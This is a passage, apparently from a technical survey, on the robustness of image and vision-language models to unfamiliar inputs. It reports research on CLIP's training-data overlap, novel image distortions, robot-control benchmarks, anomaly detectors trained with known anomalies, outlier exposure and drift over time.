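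Broad training might also help with types of anomaly that are still unknown. A network that has to recognise dogs in photographs, cartoons and embroidery may learn features that survive other changes. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, seemed to support this idea. It learned to match images with their captions, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". An open version correctly classifies about half the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Networks trained only on ImageNet do very poorly on these drawings. But CLIP's training images came from the internet, which is full of drawings, so it may do better simply because it trained on similar ones.

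### Were the test images already in the training data?

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for copies of the test drawings. They found near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of the drawings, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified about 69 percent of the duplicated drawings correctly, but only 35 percent of those with no close counterpart.

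Researchers then retrained CLIP without the web images most similar to the test drawings. For each drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that resembled the drawing more closely. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left the web collection no closer to the test than ImageNet was. Accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14 percent.

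Close copies therefore explained little of CLIP's advantage. However, the procedure could delete sketches of dogs and leave sketches of other animals, so the training data still contained sketches. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions", such as drawings and paintings. They found that at least 6.4 percent of the images in a cleaned training set from 2023 were renditions.

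In another experiment, one CLIP model was trained on 57 million photographs and no renditions at all. A second was trained on a set of the same size in which renditions replaced 13 million of the photographs. The two models were almost equally accurate on photographs, at 39.7 and 39.0 percent, but on renditions the first reached 17.8 percent and the second 40.8 percent.

Models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on random web images, and increasing the training sets from 4 million to 57 million images did not close this gap. However, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

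Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how much other styles can make up for a missing one. CLIP models trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5 percent of test sketches. Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1 percent, and adding sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3 percent. By the measure $T$ used for corruptions, the other styles supplied

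$$T=\frac{30.1-19.5}{44.3-19.5}\approx 43\%$$

of the possible improvement. Variety did not work for every style. When doodles were the missing style, the models failed even after training on all the others, apparently because they processed doodles with few of the internal features they used for other images.

When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of only some classes to the training data, accuracy on sketches of the remaining classes fell from 30.1 to 28.1 percent. They suspected that the models had learned to associate sketches with only the classes sketched in the training data. Adding sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers instead raised accuracy to 36.9 percent. A developer who adds fog only to pictures of cars might create a similar false association, so that the network classifies other objects in fog as cars.

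*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) tested methods for making a pretrained model work in new settings. The methods succeeded on images that the model already associated fairly well with the correct label, but left the other images poorly matched to their labels.

### Six distortions designed to be new

The same doubt applies to ImageNet-C, because blur, noise and compression damage are common online. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that web-trained models were unlikely to have met:

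- Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from small pictures of matching colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with up to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 patches from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

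The test applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, for a total of 131,040 distorted images.

Li and colleagues supported the claim of novelty in three ways. They searched LAION for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found images with similar damage. They showed that many models that did well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C did much worse on LAION-C. Finally, they calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two image collections as a whole. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the distance is

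$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average lists for the two collections and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the numbers vary together. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This is good evidence that the new distortions are further from web data than the old ones, but LAION may still contain images like them, since photomosaics and glitch art are established genres online. Difficulty is also an imperfect sign of novelty, because a distortion can be hard just by destroying the image.

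Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds each and had 2 seconds to choose a class. The best model, a large image network called EVA, classified 67.5 percent of images correctly. The best human scores on each of the six distortions averaged 55.2 percent, and the average observer scored 47.0 percent. Guessing would give about 6 percent. The best models and the best people scored roughly the same on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, although people beat every model on the strongest Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best models scored much higher than the best people.

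In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people recognised many distorted images that networks misclassified, so the success of web-scale models is a large change. It is also the best evidence for web-scale training, because the models were probably not trained on these distortions. But some of their success came from clues that may be unreliable elsewhere. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models used the visible background to infer what was underneath. Water, for example, is a good clue that a hidden object is a fish. A car that relied on background in this way could miss a person lying in the road, because people are rarely found there.

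### What training on the exact distortions added

To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues took a network pretrained on two billion web images and trained it further on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after this further training, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The last column gives $T$, calculated from these three scores with the ResNet-50 as the ordinary network and the further-trained network as the specialist.

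| Distortion | ResNet-50 | Web-trained network | Same network after training on the distortions | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 45.2% | 80.6% | 33% |
| Vertical Lines | 18.8% | 51.2% | 93.6% | 43% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% | 64% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 23.4% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 87% |
| Geometric Shapes | 21.2% | 64.4% | 89.8% | 63% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 24.6% | 67.4% | 29% |

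Further training raised the web-trained network's accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines distortion from 19.4 to 90.0 percent, so the distortion had not erased the objects. The gap between the two versions of the network measures information that was still in the images but that the web-trained version had not learned to use. Li and colleagues intended the experiment as a check on the test and did not recommend such training for general robustness. They suspected that the network had learned clues specific to these distortions.

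These results support both readings of web-scale training. Averaged over the distortions, accuracy was about 20 percent for the ResNet-50, 57 percent for the web-trained network and 88 percent after further training on the distortions. The web-trained network therefore achieved more than half of the total gain without deliberate training on them, although the two networks also differ in size and design, so web data may not explain all of its advantage. Yet training on the exact distortions removed about 70 percent of the remaining errors. Broad training also helped a lot with the checkerboard but little with stickers, which a developer could not have known before the test.

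LAION-C tests only one kind of anomaly, artificial distortions of images that show familiar things from the 16 classes. It does not test whether a model can cope with a new kind of object or road sign, or with a familiar object in an unfamiliar situation.

### Multimodal models in 2026

Multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, have even broader training. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the images given to 11 open models. On a test of general visual questions, 64 to 91 percent of the mild alterations lowered a model's score by no more than one percentage point. But each of the nine models in the main comparison lost 26 to 34 points under its worst alteration. The largest losses came from changing an image's resolution and from warping it slightly, as if it were printed on rubber. A mild blur like that of textured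 glass lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 1.6 for strong darkening.

None of these alterations is new, and software has resized images for decades. The result therefore shows a gap in the argument that web-scale models have few unknown types left, because a type can be common on the internet and still cause errors. Reducing the share of unknown types lowers the worst-case error only if the system handles the known types well.

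*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models under conditions closer to those a robot would meet, such as transparent objects, glare, odd camera angles and clutter. When Wu and colleagues edited such conditions into ordinary scenes, the accuracy of the Qwen3.6 models on the same questions fell from 64.3 to 40.1 percent. On the full test of about 7,200 examples, the best of 16 models, a version of Qwen3.5, scored 58.1 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 46.2 percent and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8 percent. The test limited answers to 64 tokens (a few dozen words), which may have handicapped models that reason before answering, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best.

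Larger models usually did better, but not always. Overall accuracy rose from 43.2 percent for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 55.9 percent for the 30-billion-parameter version, but accuracy on scenes with stacked objects rose only from 16.8 to 25.2 percent. In the InternVL3.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter version did worse overall than the 4-billion-parameter version. Saxena and colleagues likewise found that the number of parameters did not determine robustness. These comparisons concern model size, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues directly varied the amount of training data in their 2024 experiments.

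### Robots whose surroundings change during a task

Errors can build up when a model controls a robot, because each movement affects what the camera records next. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), world-action models start from a video model and learn to predict future observations along with the robot's actions.

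*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot-control models of both kinds on eight simulated tabletop tasks. It applies 22 types of change before a task begins and 20 types while the robot is working, such as moving the target object, blocking the robot's path or interrupting the camera feed. Without changes, the models' success rates ranged from 63.8 to 98.5 percent. Changes during the task lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. LingBot-VA, a world-action model, did best under these changes, but its success rate fell from 98.5 to 81.8 percent.

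The same kind of change could have very different effects depending on when it happened. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7 percent of attempts when the target location for an object was different from the start, but in only 29.2 percent when the location moved during the task. When the camera changed instead, it succeeded in 6.3 percent of attempts if the change was there from the start, but in 60.8 percent if it happened during the task. A developer who tests only one of these timings may badly misjudge how the system performs under the other.

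*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also includes a fairly direct test of whether robustness training carries over to different alterations. It compares two versions of a model called OpenVLA-OFT that differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on standard demonstrations, and the other also on the altered scenes of the older LIBERO-Plus test. They succeeded in 59.3 and 59.2 percent of attempts when changes were made before the task, and in 64.3 and 63.8 percent when changes were made during it. The additional training brought no visible benefit, even though LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro2.0 both include camera changes. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that robustness training on a wide range of alterations can fail to help with others.

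Further training on a few demonstrations with five types of change helped the model π0.5 handle those types in tasks left out of that training, but the gains were uneven. Its success rate rose from 19.8 to 96.3 percent when an obstacle blocked the path, but only from 8.1 to 20.8 percent when the camera's calibration changed.

Combining changes produced some of the worst results. In one case, five models each succeeded in about 70 to 99 percent of attempts under either of two changes alone, but in only 9 to 13 percent under both. All five scores under both changes are close to the 12.5 percent a model would get by always succeeding on one of the eight tasks and failing the rest, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible. π0.5 coped well with either a setback during the task or a reworded instruction, but succeeded in only 17.5 percent of attempts when it faced both. Impossible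 tasks are less likely to explain this result, because rewording an instruction does not make a task physically harder.

Other robot tests suggest that broad training helps more with changes in lighting than with changes in camera position. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models performed well under lighting changes but averaged only 58 percent success under camera changes and 60 percent under changes to the robot. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports that π0.5 had a success rate on LIBERO-Plus of 96.9 percent under new lighting and 75.4 percent under new camera positions. A model described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 points to lighting changes and 0.5 to sensor noise, but its success rate fell to 9.8 percent when the camera moved.

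One plausible explanation is that internet images show objects under almost every kind of light, but do not show how a particular robot arm should move when its camera is in a new place. If so, more web images would do little to prepare a robot for a bent camera mount.

A model that predicts the results of actions can partly compensate. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a robot-control model proposed several actions and a second model chose among them by predicting the result of each. Success on new variants of familiar objects rose from 25 to 49 percent, but success with entirely new objects or movements stayed near zero because none of the proposed actions was good enough.

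## Experiments on detectors trained with known anomalies

A detector only has to flag an anomaly, while the models in the last two sections had to give the right answer in spite of one. Learning theory rules out a detector that works for every unknown type of anomaly, but a practical one might still catch most of them. Developers often have a few real anomalies, such as faulty parts from past inspections, that they can use for training. In experiments, training on known anomalies sometimes made detectors better at catching types that were not in the training data, and sometimes much worse.

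### Two ways to build a detector

The detectors in this section flag an image if its anomaly score is above a threshold, so a high score means "anomalous" (the reverse of $s(x)$ in the first section). The false-positive rate is the share of normal images that a detector flags, and recall is the share of anomalies that it flags. If 50 of 1,000 normal images score above the threshold, the false-positive rate is 5 percent. Because the threshold affects both rates, a fair comparison of two detectors fixes one rate and compares the other.

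One design learns only from normal images and flags images that differ from them. Deep SVDD, for instance, trains a network to map normal images close to a single point and scores each image by its distance from that point. An autoencoder instead compresses and rebuilds each image, and the score is the error in the rebuilt image. The other design also learns from labelled anomalies. Deep SAD works like Deep SVDD but pushes the labelled anomalies away from the point.

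### Shirts, sneakers and boots

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors that learn only from normal data with supervised detectors that also learn from known anomalies. The first group consisted of Deep SVDD and an autoencoder, and the second of two supervised versions of each. The data were small greyscale images of clothing, satellite images of soil, and radio measurements. In each experiment, one class counted as normal, another supplied the known anomalies, and the remaining classes served as unknown anomalies. Every detector's threshold was set to target a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

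For the clothing pictures, tops were the normal class. The detectors trained on 6,000 pictures of tops, and the supervised ones also trained on 600 pictures of shirts or sneakers. The table gives average recall over 100 runs. The first column of figures is for Deep SVDD, and the others are for Deep SAD.

| Class tested | Tops only | Tops and shirts | Tops and sneakers | Tops, with half shirts and half sneakers |
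|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Shirts look much like tops. Training the detector on shirts raised its recall on coats, which were not in its training data, from 14 to 92 percent, but lowered its recall on boots from 92 to 29 percent. Average recall over the eight classes other than shirts rose only from 38 to 40 percent, so a developer who looked only at this average would have missed both changes.

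Training on sneakers, which look quite unlike tops, greatly improved recall on sandals and bags and left it about the same on the other classes. The one clear exception was in one of the four supervised models, where recall on trousers fell from 32 to 11 percent, with large differences between runs. Training on both shirts and sneakers restored most of the recall lost by training on shirts alone, but recall on trousers, which resemble neither, stayed at 5 percent.

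The choice of model affected which classes became harder to detect. A supervised autoencoder trained on shirts caught 90 percent of boots, compared with 98 percent for the ordinary autoencoder, but only 7 percent of trousers, compared with 59 percent.

Recall changed most on the radio data, which are grids of signal strength over time and frequency rather than photographs. When the known anomaly was a narrowband attack, recall rose from almost 0 to 99 percent on that attack and to 93 percent on another narrowband attack, but fell from 99 percent to 38 and 50 percent on two wideband attacks. When the known anomaly was a wideband attack, Deep SAD's recall did not drop, but it still caught at most 6 percent of the narrowband attacks.

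The satellite images provide the strongest evidence for training with known anomalies. With very damp grey soil as the normal class and red soil as the known anomaly, Deep SAD beat Deep SVDD on every other class. Recall on soil with vegetation stubble, for example, rose from 40 to 76 percent.

### How the scores shift

Let $F_0$ be the share of normal images that score below a given value, and $F_u$ the same share for an unknown type $u$. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, recall on that type is

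$$1 - F_u\big(F_0^{-1}(0.95)\big).$$

Training on known anomalies can change recall on an unknown type by changing the scores of that type or the scores of normal images. Suppose tops are normal, shirts are the known anomaly and boots are the unknown one. If the scores of tops follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of 1.33 flags 5 percent of them. If the scores of boots have the same spread around a mean of 1.6, recall on boots is about 91 percent. If training on shirts lowers the mean for boots to 1.2, recall falls to 26 percent. If the scores of boots stay the same but the standard deviation for tops doubles, the threshold has to rise to 1.66 to keep flagging 5 percent of tops, and recall on boots falls to 39 percent.

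Ye and colleagues think that known anomalies close to the normal class do more harm because they force larger changes in the scores. A network has to change its scores a lot to separate shirts from tops, and nothing in the training keeps boots far from tops as the scores change. Sneakers already differ from tops, so the network can push them further away with smaller changes.

A developer can measure such a change only with examples of the type it affects. Ye and colleagues prove, under some smoothness conditions, that a labelled sample of size proportional to $1/(r^2\varepsilon^2)$ is enough to estimate the difference in recall to within $\varepsilon$, where $r$ is the share of anomalies in the sample. For a type that has not yet appeared, $r$ is zero, so no sample is large enough.

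Clothing is an artificial test because real inspection systems don't look for boots among tops. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) points out that real defects and lesions usually differ only slightly from normal images, whereas classes borrowed from a classification dataset differ a lot. The shirt experiment is therefore the more realistic of the two, and known anomalies did more harm in it.

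### Detectors designed for unseen anomalies

Ding and colleagues studied open-set supervised anomaly detection, in which a detector learns from a few labelled anomalies but must also catch unseen types. They proposed two tests. In the mixed test, the developer receives one or ten anomalies drawn at random from all types. In the unseen-only test, the labelled anomalies all come from a single type, which is excluded from the test set.

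Researchers usually report results as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. In the unseen-only test with ten examples, an earlier supervised detector called DevNet scored 0.588 on photographs from a Mars rover, below the 0.644 of KDAD, a detector trained only on normal images. But on images from inside the digestive tract, DevNet scored 0.822 and KDAD only 0.403. Known anomalies clearly helped there, but the unseen types were closely related to the known ones, since two of the four types are forms of Barrett's oesophagus and the other two are grades of oesophagitis.

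DRA, the detector that Ding and colleagues built, tries to avoid a narrow idea of what an anomaly is by adding up several scores:

- One part of the network learns from the real anomalies.
- Another learns from artificial ones, made for instance by cutting a rectangle out of a normal image, changing its colours and pasting it elsewhere.
- A third looks at how an image's internal features differ from the average of five normal reference images.
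- A fourth part scores how normal the whole image looks, and the detector subtracts this score from the others.

On the rover photographs DRA scored 0.695, ahead of both DevNet and KDAD.

*Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces a training method, AHL, that simulates encounters with unseen types of anomaly. AHL sorts the normal images into groups and combines them with different real and artificial anomalies to make several small datasets. A separate model trains on part of each dataset and is scored on the anomalies held back from it. A final model learns from those scores, so training rewards it for detecting anomalies that were absent from the earlier step.

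More recent methods focus more on describing what is normal. DPDL, from *Distribution Prototype Diffusion Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025), draws normal images towards a set of typical patterns and pushes known anomalies away from them. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) introduced MPFM, which allows for several distinct kinds of normal image, so that rare but harmless ones raise fewer alarms.

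The table shows AUC with ten training anomalies. The first number in each cell is for the mixed test and the second for the unseen-only test.

| Detector | Fabric | Solar cells | Mars rover | Digestive tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRA (2022) | 0.893 / 0.733 | 0.845 / 0.766 | 0.848 / 0.695 | 0.834 / 0.844 |
| AHL (2023) | 0.925 / 0.747 | 0.850 / 0.788 | 0.855 / 0.721 | 0.880 / 0.854 |
| DPDL (2025) | 0.975 / 0.798 | 0.937 / 0.818 | 0.934 / 0.778 | 0.939 / 0.864 |
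| MPFM (2026) | 0.992 / 0.816 | 0.962 / 0.832 | 0.968 / 0.815 | 0.965 / 0.873 |

Detection of unseen types has improved on all four datasets, but the gap between the two tests has not closed on any of them. On fabric, the shortfall from a perfect score shrank by more than 90 percent in the mixed test (from 0.107 to 0.008) and by about 31 percent in the unseen-only test. Extra examples of a known type also helped less with unseen ones. When the number of training anomalies rose from one to ten, MPFM's score on fabric went from 0.854 to 0.992 in the mixed test, but only from 0.772 to 0.816 in the unseen-only test. (The mixed test is not a pure measure of performance on seen types, since ten examples cannot cover all 12 types of fabric defect.)

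These methods also look less impressive beside PatchCore, a stronger detector that learns only from normal images. Zhu and colleagues report that PatchCore scored 0.783 on fabric, 0.916 on solar cells, 0.809 on the rover photographs and 0.494 on the digestive tract. The first three are higher than AHL's scores on unseen types. MPFM has since scored higher than PatchCore on fabric and, very slightly, on the rover photographs, but remains well behind on solar cells. The comparison is rough because PatchCore's test included every anomaly type, but that probably makes little difference, since KDAD's average scores in the two tests differed by no more than 0.007 on these datasets.

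Whether known anomalies help or harm a detector depends partly on how far training pushes them away from normal data. *Explicit Boundary Guided Semi-Push-Pull Contrastive Learning for Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts with a network that estimates how likely each image feature is among normal images. It sets a boundary that excludes the least likely 1 percent of normal features, then trains the network to push known anomalies only just beyond it. Another version pushes them much further.

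Without any anomalies in training, AUC on unseen defects in pharmaceutical capsules was 0.941. Training with ten anomalies of one type lowered it to 0.868 with the harder push and raised it to 0.988 with the gentle push. Screws and transistors showed the same pattern, but on metal nuts both versions helped. Yao and colleagues suggest that the harder push makes the network tend to give high scores to all images, including normal ones. With the gentle push, the boundary depends only on normal images, so the known anomalies have less influence on what the detector accepts.

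*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), a paper on anomalies in networks of linked data, gives the general reason for this approach: a detector that has learned from one anomaly class can recognise an unseen class only as a departure from normality. Artificial anomalies widen the range of examples but have biases. DPDL's developers note that they often inherit features of the normal images they were made from. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, adding artificial anomalies improved results on most datasets but lowered some scores on the digestive-tract images.

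### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure replaces the handful of real anomalies with a large and varied collection of unrelated images. As *AP-OOD* (2026) explains, the collection is a stand-in, because developers can rarely find training outliers that fully represent those a system will meet. For a classifier with ten classes, training on an outlier aims at a probability of 10 percent for each class, so that the classifier admits it does not know. With $O$ as the distribution of outliers, $y_{\text{uniform}}$ as this even spread over the classes and $w$ as a weight chosen by the developer, training minimises

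$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[L(\theta,x,y)] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim O}[L(\theta,x',y_{\text{uniform}})].$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested training with known outliers on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using other natural images as the outliers. Detection improved on most sets of unfamiliar images but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the photographs used as outliers.

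Outlier exposure also reduced the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, leaving it more than 10 percent lower than after ordinary training. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images may also give them for a pedestrian in fog.

Another experiment in the same study shows that the benefit depends closely on the chosen outliers. A network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unfamiliar" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but failed with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. Tuning a detector to one set of outliers can also make it worse at detecting others. When the researchers kept only the 32 combinations of image features that were best for detecting one set of unfamiliar images, detection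 of that set improved, but detection of textures and of photographs of plants and animals became significantly worse.

The outliers used to train a detector usually come from a different dataset than the normal images, with its own cameras and image processing. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors tend to overfit such differences between datasets instead of learning what the images show. A car's detector might then miss a bear filmed by the car's own camera, because the picture has the same technical characteristics as the normal images.

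### When normal products look different

Detectors that rely on a description of normality avoid much of the bias from known anomalies, but they may treat any change as a fault. In a factory, lighting and camera positions shift over time while the products stay the same, which is covariate shift within the normal class. In the bell-curve example, if dimmer light raised every score by 0.3, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold would rise from 5 percent to 44 percent.

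*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) measured this effect on MVTec LOCO, a set of product photographs in which some products have missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. For example, a box of pushpins should have exactly one pin in each of its 15 compartments. Without adding or removing any parts, Efe and Temizel darkened the test images by 20, 40 or 60 percent, or shrank them by 5, 10 or 15 percent as if the camera had moved back.

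The table shows each detector's AUC on unchanged images, its average AUC when every image has the same alteration, and its AUC when each image randomly receives one of the six alterations or none. The first four detectors compare each test image with normal data, and the last is Efe and Temizel's own.

| Detector | Unchanged | Same alteration for all | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.750 | 0.681 |
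| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.856 | 0.623 |
| LogSAD | 0.892 | 0.775 | 0.739 |
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| New classifier | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

CSAD and SALAD were the best detectors on unaltered images, but their performance dropped the most when the images were altered, even though SALAD had the advantage of getting part of its input from the unaltered images. CSAD had trouble telling faulty products from good ones even when all the images were equally dark. SALAD still did this fairly well, but its scores changed with the conditions, so a good product in dim light could score higher than a faulty one in normal light. A separate threshold for each condition could correct much of SALAD's problem but little of CSAD's.

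The new classifier learned from synthetic anomalies. A language model proposed 20 rule violations for each product, such as two pins in one compartment, and an image editor added them to normal photographs. People checked the edited images with the help of another model. The classifier learned to separate these images from the originals and did not compare test images with normal data. The version in the table was trained without changes in brightness or zoom, yet its AUC fell by only 0.007, which is good evidence that robustness can carry over to alterations left out of training.

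The cause of this difference is less certain. CSAD and SALAD also train on artificial anomalies, so those alone cannot explain it. Efe and Temizel suggest that the classifier is stable because it compares evidence for "normal" with evidence for "faulty", both learned under the same lighting, but the blur and noise in its training may also have helped. The classifier was less accurate than CSAD and SALAD on unchanged images, so they may be the better choice where a factory can keep its lighting and cameras fixed.

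Software produced all these alterations, but real dim light also adds sensor noise and uneven shadows. Efe and Temizel cite two benchmarks that use photographs of real changes. MVTec AD 2 has a test set with randomly varied lighting, and RobustAD's developers warn that robustness to simulated changes may not carry over to real ones. They also warn that training on a benchmark's own alterations can leak information about the test, which is why Efe and Temizel left brightness and zoom out of one version. Both benchmarks mainly cover structural defects such as scratches, so they do not show whether the new classifier would keep its advantage under real changes in lighting.

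Efe and Temizel also did not separately test the classifier on real faults outside its list of violations. The classifier may handle new lighting but still miss a new kind of fault, as the detector trained on shirts missed boots.

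## Image collections ordered by date: how drift produces new anomalies

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose how the test images would differ from the training images. When a camera stays in service for ten years, its images change in ways nobody chose, often several at once. Researchers can measure the combined effect of these changes by training a model on images taken up to a certain year and testing it on later ones. Such tests capture real changes at the pace they occurred, but they rarely show which change caused a model's errors.

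### Six ways in which time produces anomalies

| Change over time | Example | Does the image itself look unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| New things come into existence | A company launches a delivery robot shaped like a dog | Usually, unless the new thing imitates a familiar one |
| Rare things become common | Travellers start to wear face masks | Yes, though the training set may contain a few similar images |
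| Familiar things combine in new ways | A city lets cyclists ride against the traffic in one-way streets | Each part looks ordinary |
| Cameras or image processing change | A software update sharpens every picture | Often only in ways that people do not notice |
| The system moves to new places | A robotaxi service expands from a desert city to a snowy one | Sometimes |
| A label changes its meaning | A city bans electric scooters from its pavements | No |

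A detector that flags unusual images cannot catch a change of label, so the operator has to learn of it another way, such as from the text of the new law. A detector that checks objects one by one can also miss the cyclist, because only the direction of travel is new. A change of camera or processing, such as a hospital replacing a scanner, can alter pixel values enough to cause a network to make errors even when people see nothing odd.

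A rare anomaly can do more harm just by becoming common. Suppose a face recognition system fails on 20 percent of masked faces. If 0.1 percent of travellers wear masks, masks cause failures for 0.02 percent of travellers, which few operators would notice. If 80 percent wear them, masks cause failures for 16 percent of travellers, even though neither the system nor the masks have changed.

### Training on the past and testing on later years

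Earlier studies of drift had mostly looked at one field at a time. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) brought together five dated datasets under common rules, and more recent studies build on its design. Two of the five contain images. Yearbook contains portraits from American high schools, and a model has to label each student as male or female. FMoW-Time contains satellite images, which a model has to sort into 62 kinds of land use.

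In the simpler of the two *Wild-Time* tests, researchers train a model on images from before a single cutoff date, then compare its accuracy on held-back images from the same years with its accuracy on later ones. With a cutoff of 1970, ordinary training gave 98.0 percent accuracy on held-back portraits but 79.5 percent on later ones, and 63.1 percent in the worst year. On satellite images, with 2015 as the last training year, accuracy fell less, from 58.1 to 54.1 percent.

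None of the 13 training methods in the comparison was consistently better than ordinary training. One was a version of distributionally robust optimisation that treated different spans of years as the distributions to protect against. It scored 77.1 percent on later portraits and 43.9 percent on later satellite images, below ordinary training on both. Of two data augmentation methods, LISA scored above ordinary training on the portraits, at 83.7 percent, and mixup scored below it, at 76.7 percent. But ordinary training's portrait scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points over three runs, so these differences on the portraits may be due to chance.

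These datasets cannot show how often drift does harm, because Yao and colleagues selected only those on which accuracy fell substantially over time. They also required the change to be gradual, which excludes sudden events such as a pandemic.

The second *Wild-Time* test retrains the model at regular intervals and tests each version on the next few periods. Holzinger and Colletti arrange the results of such tests in a drift matrix. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is the accuracy of a model trained on everything up to period $i$ and tested on period $j$. Here is an invented example with three periods:

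| Trained through | Tested on 1950 | Tested on 1960 | Tested on 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 96% | 90% | 76% |
| 1960 | 95% | 94% | 80% |
| 1970 | 95% | 93% | 86% |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, gives each model's accuracy on held-back images from its last training year. The three entries above the diagonal give accuracy on years that the model had not reached. The decay is the difference between the two averages:

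$$\text{decay} = \operatorname{mean}_i M_{ii} - \operatorname{mean}_{j>i} M_{ij} = 92\% - 82\% = 10 \text{ points}.$$

### A century of school portraits

Holzinger and Colletti calculated drift matrices for 37,921 Yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, with a new cutoff in each of 104 years. They trained 12 networks on the portraits alone. They also tested nine frozen pretrained encoders, networks that have already learned from another, usually much larger, image collection. Their parameters stay fixed, and only a final layer learns the new task.

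| Model | Accuracy on last training year | Accuracy on later years | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
| Frozen encoder with the best later accuracy | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 points |
| Frozen encoder with the smallest decay | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
| Smallest simple network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |

Convolutional networks, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate models on their last training year, but the best of them lost about 14 points of accuracy on later years. The simple network, which treats the image as a list of pixel values, lost about half as much but started from a much lower accuracy. The frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

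Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the details that best separate the two classes in one period also go out of date fastest. They examined which pixels most affected each network's output. A convolutional network trained through 1970 relied mainly on the area around the eyes, while a simple network used the whole picture, including the background. However, they did not test which details had changed. The networks also differed in size, and the smallest convolutional network decayed less than the larger ones, so size may explain part of the pattern.

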